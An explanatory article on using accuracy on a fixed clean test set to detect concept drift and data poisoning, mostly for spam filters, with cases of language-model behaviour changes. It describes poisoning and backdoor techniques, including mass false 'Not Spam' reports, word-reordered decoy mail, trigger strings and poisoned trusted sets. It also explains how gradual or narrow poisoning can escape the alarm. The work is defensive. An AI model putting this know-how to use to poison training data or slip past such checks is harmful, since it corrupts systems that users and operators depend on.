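# Accuracy on a fixed clean test set as an alarm for concept drift and data poisoning

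## The alarm, its origin and the terms it rests on

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as mail into spam and wanted mail, or network traffic into normal and hostile. Operators usually keep training a classifier after they put it to use, because the mail or traffic keeps changing, and any round of training can go wrong. One common safeguard is a labelled test set that the operators believe to be correct, keep out of training and never change. They measure the accuracy of every new version of the model on this fixed clean set, and treat a fall as a sign that the world has changed or that someone has tampered with the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed an early form of this check for software that detects break-ins to computer networks.

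### A spam filter from training to retraining

To build a spam filter, for example, a mail provider's engineers collect many old messages, each labeled as spam or wanted. During training, a learning algorithm searches for the rule that best reproduces those labels. In deployment, the filter receives new mail without labels and moves whatever it classifies as spam into a separate folder.

While the filter runs, the provider collects new data. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google did this. Users clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam", and Google used the clicks to score each sender's reputation and to learn new classification rules. The provider needs fresh data because spammers adapt. During a phishing campaign against one bank's customers, according to the same paper, the source and content of the messages can change by the hour. So the engineers periodically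 retrain the filter on a span of recent mail, called the training window, to produce a candidate for the next release.

Engineers run the fixed clean test set after retraining a filter and before releasing it. Suppose the set holds 10,000 messages that staff labelled by hand two years ago. The current filter classifies 9,810 of them correctly and the retrained candidate 9,540, a fall of 2.7 percentage points. If the engineers count that as an alarm, they can hold the release, which disrupts little because no one is using the new filter yet. If the candidate is already live, they can roll back to the previous version. Either way, they would want to investigate the new training data, for instance by checking for a flood of "Not Spam" clicks from a small group of accounts.

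Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends a gate of this kind, a "golden dataset" that a classifier must predict accurately before it goes into production. His example of the danger is Gmail, where spammers reported masses of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter's boundary. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not report whether a golden dataset caught any of them.

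All of this assumes the filter is retrained. A frozen filter classifies the same 10,000 messages the same way every time, so its score cannot fall.

### What accuracy counts

Write f for the current version of the model, and let the fixed clean set consist of n messages x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ. Then

clean accuracy = (number of messages i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

This formula weights every error equally, which is a defect for spam filtering. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, points out that a missed spam message is a slight irritation while a blocked legitimate message can be a disaster, and he calls accuracy an unrealistic and misleading measure for such a filter. In one calculation he assumes that a wrongly blocked message is about ten times as bad as a missed spam. If each missed spam counts as one unit of harm, 200 errors in 10,000 messages could do 200 units of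 harm if all were missed spam, or about 2,000 if all were blocked legitimate messages, and clean accuracy would be 98% either way. An operator can address this by recording the two kinds of error separately on the same fixed set.

### Three ways for the mail to change

Let x be a message and y its correct label. P(x,y) is the probability that a piece of incoming mail is message x with correct label y, and it factors in two ways:

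P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) describes what mail arrives, P(y|x) is the probability that each label is correct for a given message, P(y) is how common spam is overall, and P(x|y) describes what spam and wanted mail each look like.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) gives an example in which users start to regard as spam a category of normal mail that they used to accept. If that category includes a shop's weekly newsletter, a filter that lets the newsletter through was right before the change and is wrong after it, even though the newsletter itself has not changed.

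In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Fawcett lists ways spammers disguise their text, such as writing "v.ia.g.ra" or inserting invisible formatting codes in the middle of words. Anyone reading such a message a year earlier would also have called it spam, but these messages were less common then, and a filter trained on few examples of them may let them through.

Label shift is a change in P(y), here the share of spam, while spam and wanted mail each look the same as before. That share can change a lot in a short time. Fawcett cites Kristian Eide's month-long count of his own mail, in which spam ranged from 32% to 90% of a day's messages.

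These three definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x), so a change in P(y) alone also changes P(y|x) for ambiguous messages. If some wording is equally common in spam and in wanted mail, a message with that wording is spam with probability 0.32 on Eide's quietest day and 0.9 on his worst, even though nobody has changed their mind about what counts as spam. It is clearer to reserve the term concept drift for cases where the right answer itself has changed.

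Whether a change counts as concept drift also depends on how x represents the input. Fawcett notes that the word "nigeria" was not a strong predictor of spam before the "Nigerian money" fraud became popular. For a filter that represents mail as single words, P(spam | "nigeria") then rose sharply, which is concept drift. For a human who reads whole messages, the fraud letter was spam from the first day, so the concept did not change. Many writers also use the term more broadly. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* counts changes in P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) all as types of concept drift.

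### Data poisoning

The alarm is also supposed to catch data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. A spam filter that learns from its users' mail and clicks is easy to poison because anyone can send mail and open an account.

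Availability poisoning makes a model perform so badly overall that people can no longer use it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe an attacker who sends spam padded with ordinary words. After training on enough of these messages, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail.

Targeted poisoning aims at chosen inputs or a chosen group and leaves the rest mostly unaffected. The 2010 paper gives an example. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail with the text "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell the two messages apart. If it has retrained on the harmless version as wanted mail, the pitch gets through. The attacker's main difficulty is timing, because the filter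 has to retrain on the harmless mail before the campaign begins.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 experiment in which Gu and co-workers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class they chose. The classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In a spam filter, the trigger might be an odd string of characters at the foot of a message. A backdoor requires control over both the training data and the later inputs. That is a real obstacle in most settings, but a spammer already controls the later inputs because he writes the spam.

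### Four measurements

People often confuse four quantities when they talk about "monitoring the model". The quantities differ in which mail they use and whether they require correct labels.

| Measurement | Mail | Correct labels | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | the fixed clean set | yes, made once | each new version |
| Live accuracy | current mail | yes, new ones every time | the version in service |
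| Input statistics | current mail against an earlier period | none | none, or the outputs of the version in service |
| Agreement between versions | any sample, usually current mail | none | old and new together |

Live accuracy is what the provider cares about, and it is the hardest to measure. Taylor and his co-authors explain that clicks are a poor substitute for labels because many users never click, those who click mark only mistakes, and many rarely open the spam folder, so wrongly blocked messages go unreported. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it can end up in the training data labeled as wanted mail.

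Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, which sets out Google's advice to engineers, suggests a cleaner way to measure in its chapter *Training-Serving Skew*. Engineers deliver a small random share of all traffic to users unfiltered, though some users then receive spam. If the share is used only for measurement, 0.1% or even 0.001% may be enough, since ten thousand examples give a fairly accurate estimate.

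Tests on input statistics need no labels. For each week of an archive of spam from 2002, Fawcett tested whether each word appeared significantly more often than its average for the year, and found that "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" all surged in week 18. Such a test shows that the mail has changed, but not whether the filter handles the new mail badly.

Agreement compares the outputs of two models. *Human Analysis of the System*, another chapter of the Google guide, recommends measuring how far a new model's results differ from the production model's before any user sees them. Bursztein suggests a "dark launch", in which the new classifier runs on real traffic and engineers compare its output with the old one's. If the two agree on 97% of messages, the engineers know how much has changed and which 3% to examine, but not which model was right about those messages. Some disagreement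 is expected, since a retrained filter is supposed to differ somewhere.

Compared with these, clean accuracy has several advantages. It is cheap, because the operator pays for the labels once and then only for the computing time to run each candidate over the set. It needs no new labels, so the operator can get the result before release instead of waiting for users to complain. It counts errors directly, whereas a test on word frequencies can raise an alarm over a change that harms nobody. It also separates changes in the model from changes in the mail. When live accuracy drops from 98% to 96%, the filter may have got worse or the mail may have got harder to classify. A drop on the fixed set comes from the model, because the mail is the same as last time.

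The method also has official support for one class of attack, availability poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues write that this attack is usually detectable by monitoring standard metrics such as accuracy, but that catching it so late may be less desirable than preventing it during training.

### The special test set of 2006

Barreno, Nelson, Sears, Joseph and Tygar, then at Berkeley, used a different example, an intrusion detection system that labels each network event as normal or as an intrusion. They asked whether an attacker could send it events that would make it learn the wrong rule. One defence they suggested is to test the trained system on a "special test set" of several known intrusions, variants of them, and some random points similar to them. They wrote that "misclassifying a disproportionately high number of intrusions could indicate compromises".

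That set contained the attacks its owners feared. An ordinary clean set, which is a sample of everyday mail with good labels, contains them only by luck. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 messages in the provider's set resemble a scam that a poisoner wants to slip through, and the poisoning succeeds completely. Clean accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which nobody will notice, but a separate count on those 20 messages goes from nearly all right to all wrong. Barreno and colleagues were proposing the second kind of count. Bursztein's golden dataset also ideally includes curated attacks, mixed with normal content. An operator who scores only everyday mail leaves out the part of the 2006 idea that was meant to detect attacks.

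The proposal is only a few sentences long. It gives no size for the set, no threshold for "disproportionately high" and no requirement that the set stay the same from one training run to the next. It does not appear in the paper's summary table of defences. The section on defences opens with a warning that the work is speculative and that how well the techniques perform in practice is a topic for future research.

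Four years later the group tested a related method on a real spam filter, SpamBayes. They trained the filter with and without each new message, compared the accuracy of the two versions on a "quiz set" of labelled mail, and rejected any message that markedly reduced accuracy. Barreno and colleagues found that this caught every message of an attack meant to spoil the filter for all mail. Against an attack on a single future email, it caught between 7% and 25% of the attack messages, depending on how much of that email the attacker had guessed. This was not a trial of a fixed clean set, because the quiz sets came from the existing training mail and the method judged messages one at a time. But the results are a first hint that an accuracy check will miss much of an attack aimed at a single email.

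The 2006 paper also introduced terms that later work still builds on. A causative attack, such as data poisoning, alters the training process by influencing the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training unchanged and looks for weaknesses in the existing model, for example by probing it until a disguised message gets through. Either type can also be classified by the damage it does. An integrity attack gets hostile input classified as normal, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable. Attacks also range from targeted, aimed at a particular point, to indiscriminate.

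Availability poisoning in the modern sense is thus a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability, and the spammer with the watches mounts a causative, targeted attack on integrity. The modern terms do not fit the 2006 scheme perfectly. Training a filter to block one competitor's mail is a targeted availability attack in that scheme, but it affects a test set as targeted poisoning does, because the filter classifies only a few messages differently.

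The alarm cannot detect exploratory attacks, since they change neither the model nor the test set. It can in principle detect causative attacks, but Barreno and his co-authors warned that when a system trains continuously, an adversary can change it gradually, and that such attacks may be hard to detect. Later in the same paper they analyze a simple case, in which a detector retrains on whatever it last accepted as normal while an attacker shifts it step by step towards the intrusion he wants to hide.

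## What a drop on a fixed set can and cannot show

In the spam example, the retrained filter classified 270 fewer of the 10,000 test messages correctly than the filter in service. The engineers would like to conclude that the mail has drifted or that someone has poisoned the training data. To get there they need four premises:

- The labels in the fixed clean set are still right.
- The fall is too large to be chance.
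- Only the training data changed between the two versions.
- Retraining on honest new mail would not have caused the fall.

A statistical test can assess whether chance explains a drop. The other assumptions needed to infer a problem from a drop are harder to check, and each can fail in ordinary operation. A steady score is even weaker evidence that the filter is healthy, and it is no evidence if nobody retrains the model.

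### A frozen model always gets the same score

Let f now be the whole deployed program, including the steps that prepare a message for the model, and let A(f) be its clean accuracy. If the filter is frozen and deterministic, it gives the same output for xᵢ every time. The test messages xᵢ and their labels yᵢ are also fixed, so A(f) is the same on every run.

Live accuracy in month t is

Lₜ(f) = Σ Pₜ(x,y) · 1[f(x) = y]

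Here the sum runs over all possible messages and labels, Pₜ(x,y) is P(x,y) for that month's mail, and 1[…] equals 1 if the equation inside the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Spammers and users can change Pₜ as much as they like. Live accuracy depends on Pₜ but clean accuracy does not, so live accuracy could fall to zero while clean accuracy stayed at 98%. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) calls this silent degradation, because accuracy decays without any error signal.

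If an operator scores a frozen mail filter on the same test set every Monday, the result will change only if somebody has altered the model file, the test set or the code that connects them. The test is useful for detecting those alterations, but it cannot detect changes in the incoming mail.

When there are two versions, an old one f and a new one f′, the change in the score is

A(f′) − A(f) = (gains − losses) / n

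A gain is a message that only the new version of the filter classifies correctly, and a loss is one that only the old version does. A fall of 2.7 percentage points on 10,000 messages could be 270 losses and no gains, or 1,270 losses and 1,000 gains. If gains and losses are equal, the score stays the same, however many messages the two versions classify differently.

A change in the world can affect the score only if it alters the recent mail, the engineers retrain the filter on that mail, and the retrained filter behaves differently on the old test messages. A provider that retrains every three months may therefore wait nearly three months before a change in the mail can affect the score.

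The proof needs a small change for large language models (programs trained to predict text), because their answers usually vary from run to run. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Most services pick each next word at random from the likely ones. The calculations also vary slightly, because a server handles many customers' requests together and successive requests may go to different machines. If question i gets a right answer with probability qᵢ, the expected score is the average of the qᵢ. That average stays constant as long as the model and the way it runs stay the same, and the scores of single runs vary around it.

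### A worked example

Suppose a two-class spam filter is right 95% of the time on every kind of input. Users then start to regard shop newsletters, which they used to want, as spam. Newsletters make up 10% of both live mail and the fixed clean set.

If the engineers leave the filter alone, it is still right 95% of the time on the other 90% of the mail. On newsletters it is now right only in the 5% of cases where it used to be wrong. Live accuracy becomes

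0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

Clean accuracy stays at 95%, because the model is frozen.

If the engineers retrain the filter, and the new one learns the new rule as well as the old one learned the old rule, live accuracy goes back to 95%. But newsletters in the fixed set are still labeled as wanted mail. The new filter marks 95% of them as spam, so the same calculation gives a clean accuracy of 86%.

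Now suppose that users still want their newsletters, but a rival of the shops uses fake accounts to report the newsletters as spam. The engineers retrain on those reports, and the filter wrongly learns that the newsletters are spam. Judged by the true labels, it scores 86% on both the fixed set and live mail. But if the provider estimates live accuracy from user reports that come from the same fake accounts, it will measure 95%.

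| Situation | Clean accuracy | Live accuracy, true labels | Live accuracy, labels as collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Users change their minds, frozen model | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| Users change their minds, retrained model | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Users do not change their minds, model retrained on poisoned labels | 86% | 86% | 95% |

The alarm does not go off while the frozen filter fails on nearly every newsletter, but it does go off once the engineers have fixed the problem. Rolling back to the old version after a drop raises live accuracy by nine points if the cause was an attack, but lowers it by nine if tastes really changed.

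Measuring accuracy on the collected labels as well does not show whether those labels are honest or fake. In both cases, the operator sees 86% on the fixed set and 95% on the collected labels after retraining. If the attacker's labels match what honest users would have reported, the training data are identical, and so are the retrained filters. The operator then cannot tell an attack from a change of taste by examining the model, and needs a source the attacker does not control to find out what users want.

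The example makes the alarm look more sensitive than it may be, because it assumes that newsletters make up the same share of the fixed set as of live mail. If their share of the fixed set is s, clean accuracy after retraining is 0.95 − 0.9s. At 2%, clean accuracy falls by only 1.8 points, although the same poisoning still lowers accuracy on live mail by nine points. If the set contains no newsletters, clean accuracy does not fall. The same is true for any kind of message that first appeared after staff collected the set, such as spam using a disguise invented last month, because the set contains no examples of it.

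### Falls caused by honest new data

Concept drift on messages in the set always violates the premise that the labels are still right, as the newsletter example does. If the correct answer for a message has changed, its old label is wrong, and the retrained filter is marked wrong for classifying the message correctly. An engineer who can show that every label is still right has ruled out concept drift on those messages and needs another explanation for the fall. Labels can go out of date quickly. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) warns that a test set may represent production perfectly today and be hopelessly out of date next week.

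Correct adaptation can lower the score even if every label is right. In Eide's month of mail, the share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 test messages, 200 spam and 300 wanted, use wording that is equally common in spam and in wanted mail. A filter trained when spam is at 32% does best to let such messages through, and gets 300 of the 500 right. If it retrains when spam is at 90%, it does best to block them, and gets only 200 right, so clean accuracy falls by one percentage point. On the live mail of that period, the new rule is right for 90% of these ambiguous messages and the old rule for only 10%.

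Accuracy can also drop without any attack because of forgetting, in which a model gets worse at kinds of input that are missing from recent training data. If the engineers train each version from scratch on the last three months of mail, the filter has no examples of anything older. If they update one model step by step, new adjustments can overwrite parameter values it needed for older cases. Suppose 300 of 10,000 test messages are tax scams that arrive every April. A filter retrained in October might go from classifying 285 of them correctly to 120, which lowers clean accuracy by 1.65 points, and users would not notice until the scams returned in spring.

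In that case the alarm is useful because it gives the provider six months' warning. But if the 300 messages advertised a product that nobody sells any more, the same fall would not harm users. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so somebody has to check which messages the new filter gets wrong and judge whether that kind of mail will come back.

### Falls with no change in the training data

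It is a strong assumption that only the training data changed, because a deployed classifier has many other parts. For instance, an engineer might change the code that prepares messages so that it converts all text to lower case. If the filter had learned that "FREE" in capitals is a sign of spam, it loses that evidence, and clean and live accuracy can both fall without any retraining. The fixed set reveals the problem only if the operator stores raw messages and runs them through the current code. If the operator instead stored inputs prepared by the old code, the test bypasses the new code and the score stays the same.

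Operators also compress models to make them cheaper to run. They may store the parameters at lower precision (quantization), delete some of them (pruning), or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one (distillation). Any of these can change some answers, but a fixed set of questions may not show the change.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this on five language models with public parameters, making 58 variants of each by pruning, adding noise or a little extra training. One of their detectors gave the original and the variant 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compared their accuracy question by question. It detected pruning reliably only once about a sixteenth of the weights had been removed. A detector that used the probabilities of the model's first output token (a word or part of a word) detected pruning reliably when about a thousandth had been removed. Comparing question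 by question favored the accuracy method, because in an overall score gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

Many firms now use a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers, through an API. They usually control neither the model nor the software around it. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 such services from ten providers for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public parameters, where customers might expect the most stability. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the text they mapped to changed. The researchers attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, which converts between text and tokens.

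No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so the count of 37 changes may be too low, but they had no independent record to check it against.

Tampering can also occur outside the training data. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt, the instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An engineer who attributed any resulting drop in accuracy to poisoned data would have found nothing in the training records. Rescoring the old version on the current software is a quick check for many such causes, because training cannot have lowered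 the score of a frozen version.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on the same questions. One set asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. These labels cannot go out of date, because whether a number is prime never changes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

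Chance does not plausibly explain GPT-4's 33-point drop. The same researchers measured how often a single version gave a different answer when they repeated a question, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports their figures as 2.8% and 7.0%. So two of the four premises hold here about as well as they ever will, but outsiders did not know what OpenAI had changed.

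Chen and colleagues traced much of the fall to the June version of GPT-4 not following the prompt's instruction to reason step by step. The March version followed it, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version's answers averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]". Without the instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%.

The first version of the paper used 500 numbers that were all prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to that version, objected that a model could score well on such a set by always answering "prime". The reply tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 had almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability. It argued that a model gets its abilities from an expensive first stage of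 training that developers do not repeat, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning changes how the model responds.

That objection does not fully explain away the revised result, in which half the numbers are composite and GPT-4 still falls from 84% to 51%. The likely explanation is that the two groups chose different composites. The reply's test set excluded every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5. In the examples they print, the March version handled such cases correctly. So the same update looks like a collapse on a set of primes, a large improvement on a set of hard composites, and something in between on a mixture. The accuracy figure alone reflects the choice of test questions as much as it reflects the model.

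For a deployed classifier, the distinction between behaviour and ability matters less than the reply suggests. If a filter starts blocking wanted mail, it doesn't help users that a differently worded prompt would have produced the right answer. The reply accepts this point for users, whose working methods can break whether behaviour or ability has changed. But the distinction does matter for diagnosis, because a new prompt might repair a change in behaviour, and such a change need not involve tampering.

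Large swings like these may also be unusual. According to Chen and colleagues, *ChatLog* (2023) repeatedly gave ChatGPT the same benchmark questions and found mostly shifts below 5%. But a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Kirgis and co-workers, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

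### Faults that evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers a case of the opposite kind, in which users noticed a problem and the tests did not. In August and early September 2025, many people complained that the company's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three faults, all in the infrastructure that runs the models:

- A routing error sent some requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs.
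- A misconfiguration occasionally inserted unlikely tokens, so that a user who wrote in English might find Thai characters in the answer.
- A change to the code that selects each token exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable token.

Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

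The routing error was hard to detect with an average because it affected only about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first. Even if all of them had failed, accuracy on a test spread evenly over normal traffic would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. Accuracy on a separate copy of the model, with no routing, would not have fallen at all. After Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, the share of affected requests reached 16% in the worst hour. The damage was uneven because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

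OpenAI had a similar fault in its coding tool Codex. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may output caused some answers to switch language mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In May 2026 OpenAI also investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. Pingoru's copy of OpenAI's status notices, *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), lists a fix within hours but no cause.

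Anthropic received a second round of user complaints in spring 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Fortune, 14 April). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its coding product and related tools. The changes did not affect the API, so a customer who scored a fixed set through the API would have seen no drop in accuracy from them.

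In early March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, but it considered the added speed worth the loss until users objected. Later that month, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A test cannot trigger that bug unless it leaves a session idle for more than an hour, however many questions it contains.

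The last change was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no regression in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

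## What makes a test set fixed, clean and held out

Scoring two versions of a filter on the same 10,000 messages is a fair comparison only if the test set is fixed, clean and held out. It is fixed if the messages and their labels stay the same from one release to the next. It is clean if every label is right and no attacker has influenced the contents. It is held out if none of its messages, or close copies of them, have affected the filter, either through training or through the engineers' choice of which candidate to release. The longer a set stays fixed, the harder it is to keep clean and held out, because more of its labels go out of date and its messages are more likely to end up in training data.

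### How a fixed set ages

A fixed set records what the right answers were on the day staff labelled it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked how many answers were out of date in five public question sets used to test what language models know. One set, published in 2023, still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. The researchers selected the questions whose answers can change and used a program to look up the current answers online. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to those questions were out of date in July 2025.

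These percentages leave out questions whose answers never change. Some of the mismatches are probably mistakes by the search program. When people checked a sample of its answers, about 90% matched the evidence it had found. On the same changeable questions, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for a current answer 17% to 24% of the time, depending on the set. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models lose more marks this way, but their results are mixed. On all five sets, a small Llama 3.2 model from 2024 lost fewer marks this way than a larger Llama 2 model from 2023.

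Suppose that spam filter users' tastes change enough to make 0.5% of the test set's labels wrong every quarter, and that the filter is retrained each quarter and learns the new tastes perfectly. Clean accuracy then falls by about half a point per release and four points in two years, although users see no decline. Engineers who investigate several of these falls and find nothing wrong will probably stop investigating. A poisoning attack that lowers accuracy by half a point would look like another quarter's change in tastes.

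Like spam filters, malware classifiers have trouble with new kinds of input. *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of how researchers evaluate malware classifiers, warns that good results on past malware can mislead because new families keep appearing.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists changes of this kind, such as a task that no longer matters or labels whose meaning has shifted, among its reasons to retire a test set. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) recommends periodic tests on a holdout set only where both the data and the model are known to be stable. That would rule out the alarm where operators most want one, but the advice is about estimating a model's current accuracy, and a fixed set can still be useful for comparing versions of a model.

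### Replacing the set without losing the comparison

If engineers replaced the old set with 10,000 newly labelled recent messages, the new score might not be comparable with the old one, even if staff followed the same procedure. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) drew three new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All three came from the same pool of images, and the researchers removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The sets differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that each image showed its class. Compared with the original test set, existing models scored on average 11.8 points lower on the set with the least agreement and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most.

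If the previous filter can still run, the engineers can simply score it on the new set as well and compare the two versions there. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in obscure languages, applies this rule by rerunning every model it reports whenever it adds problems. A full replacement still loses the long record. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) objects to constantly renewed tests because they leave no stable benchmark for tracking progress over time.

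A compromise is to keep a permanent core and add dated batches to it. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle evidence that conflicts with what they have learned, recommends rerunning a fixed group of questions and scoring a newly added group. It advises reporting the two scores separately, because new questions differ from old ones in date and difficulty. It also recommends keeping every question's identifier, date, answer and model output, so that people can interpret later changes.

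Separate scores for the core and a newly labelled batch can distinguish the two causes in the newsletter example, where accuracy on the core falls by the same amount whether users changed their minds or a rival poisoned the reports. Retraining raises accuracy on the new batch from 86% to 95% if tastes changed, and lowers it from 95% to 86% if the reports were poisoned. But if staff copied the batch's labels from user reports, they would bring the poison into the test set.

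Dated batches also allow a test that the core cannot provide. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) point out in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* that monitoring concept drift reverses the usual arrangement by testing one fixed model on several test sets collected over time. If a frozen filter scores 95% on the spring batch and 86% on the autumn batch, the mail has changed, unless staff chose or labelled the two batches differently.

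Updating the test set requires more labelling, and operators have to decide how often to do it. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) lists several tests that update monthly or weekly, including LiveBench and LiveCodeBench. *EsoLang-Bench* plans to add at least 40 private problems every six months from November 2026. It will publish accuracy on the public and private problems together, which helps to keep the private ones secret but mixes the two comparisons that *FutureBench* keeps separate. A batch of 40 would also be too small for most alarms, since each item would change accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

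### Wrong labels in trusted sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten well-known test sets. They used models' predictions to flag suspicious labels, then showed the flagged items to crowd workers, five per item. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, with large differences between sets:

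| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs in 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews, positive or negative | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs in 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 10.12% |

These are lower bounds, because the method misses errors the models did not flag. When experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which puts ImageNet's true rate closer to 20%. That figure includes images that fit two labels equally well.

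Correcting the errors barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the wrongly labelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. They also simulated noisier test sets by randomly removing correctly labelled images. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected accuracy once the share of originally mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

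Wrong labels affect an alarm less than a ranking of unrelated models, because successive versions of a filter usually make similar predictions and most of the effect cancels when their scores are compared. But wrong labels can still cause a false alarm. If 300 of the provider's 10,000 labels are wrong, roughly the rate in the film reviews, then the filter in service, which scores 9,810, must agree with at least 110 of the wrong labels. A retrained filter that classified every message correctly would score only 9,700, so clean accuracy would fall by 1.1 points even though the filter had improved.

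The engineers can find many such cases by having staff relabel the messages on which the two versions disagree. They should then rescore both versions, because correcting the labels creates a new test set.

### Poison inside the trusted set

A trusted set can also contain items planted by an attacker. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five defences against poisoning that each need a small set of clean examples. They measured each defence before and after mixing a few poisoned items into that set.

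| Defence | Poisoned items in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result after contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | catches 99.95% | catches 3.11% |
| MNTD, finds models with backdoors | 10 of 1,000 | detection score 99.92 (guessing gives 50) | 62.78 |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | attack still works 12.58% of the time | 81.82% |
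| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | attack still works 18.83% of the time | 62.67% |
| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.18% accuracy | 81.84% |

The paper's summary says that all five deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% poison. The table supports a weaker claim, since Neural Cleanse was tested with 3% and MW-Net with 20%.

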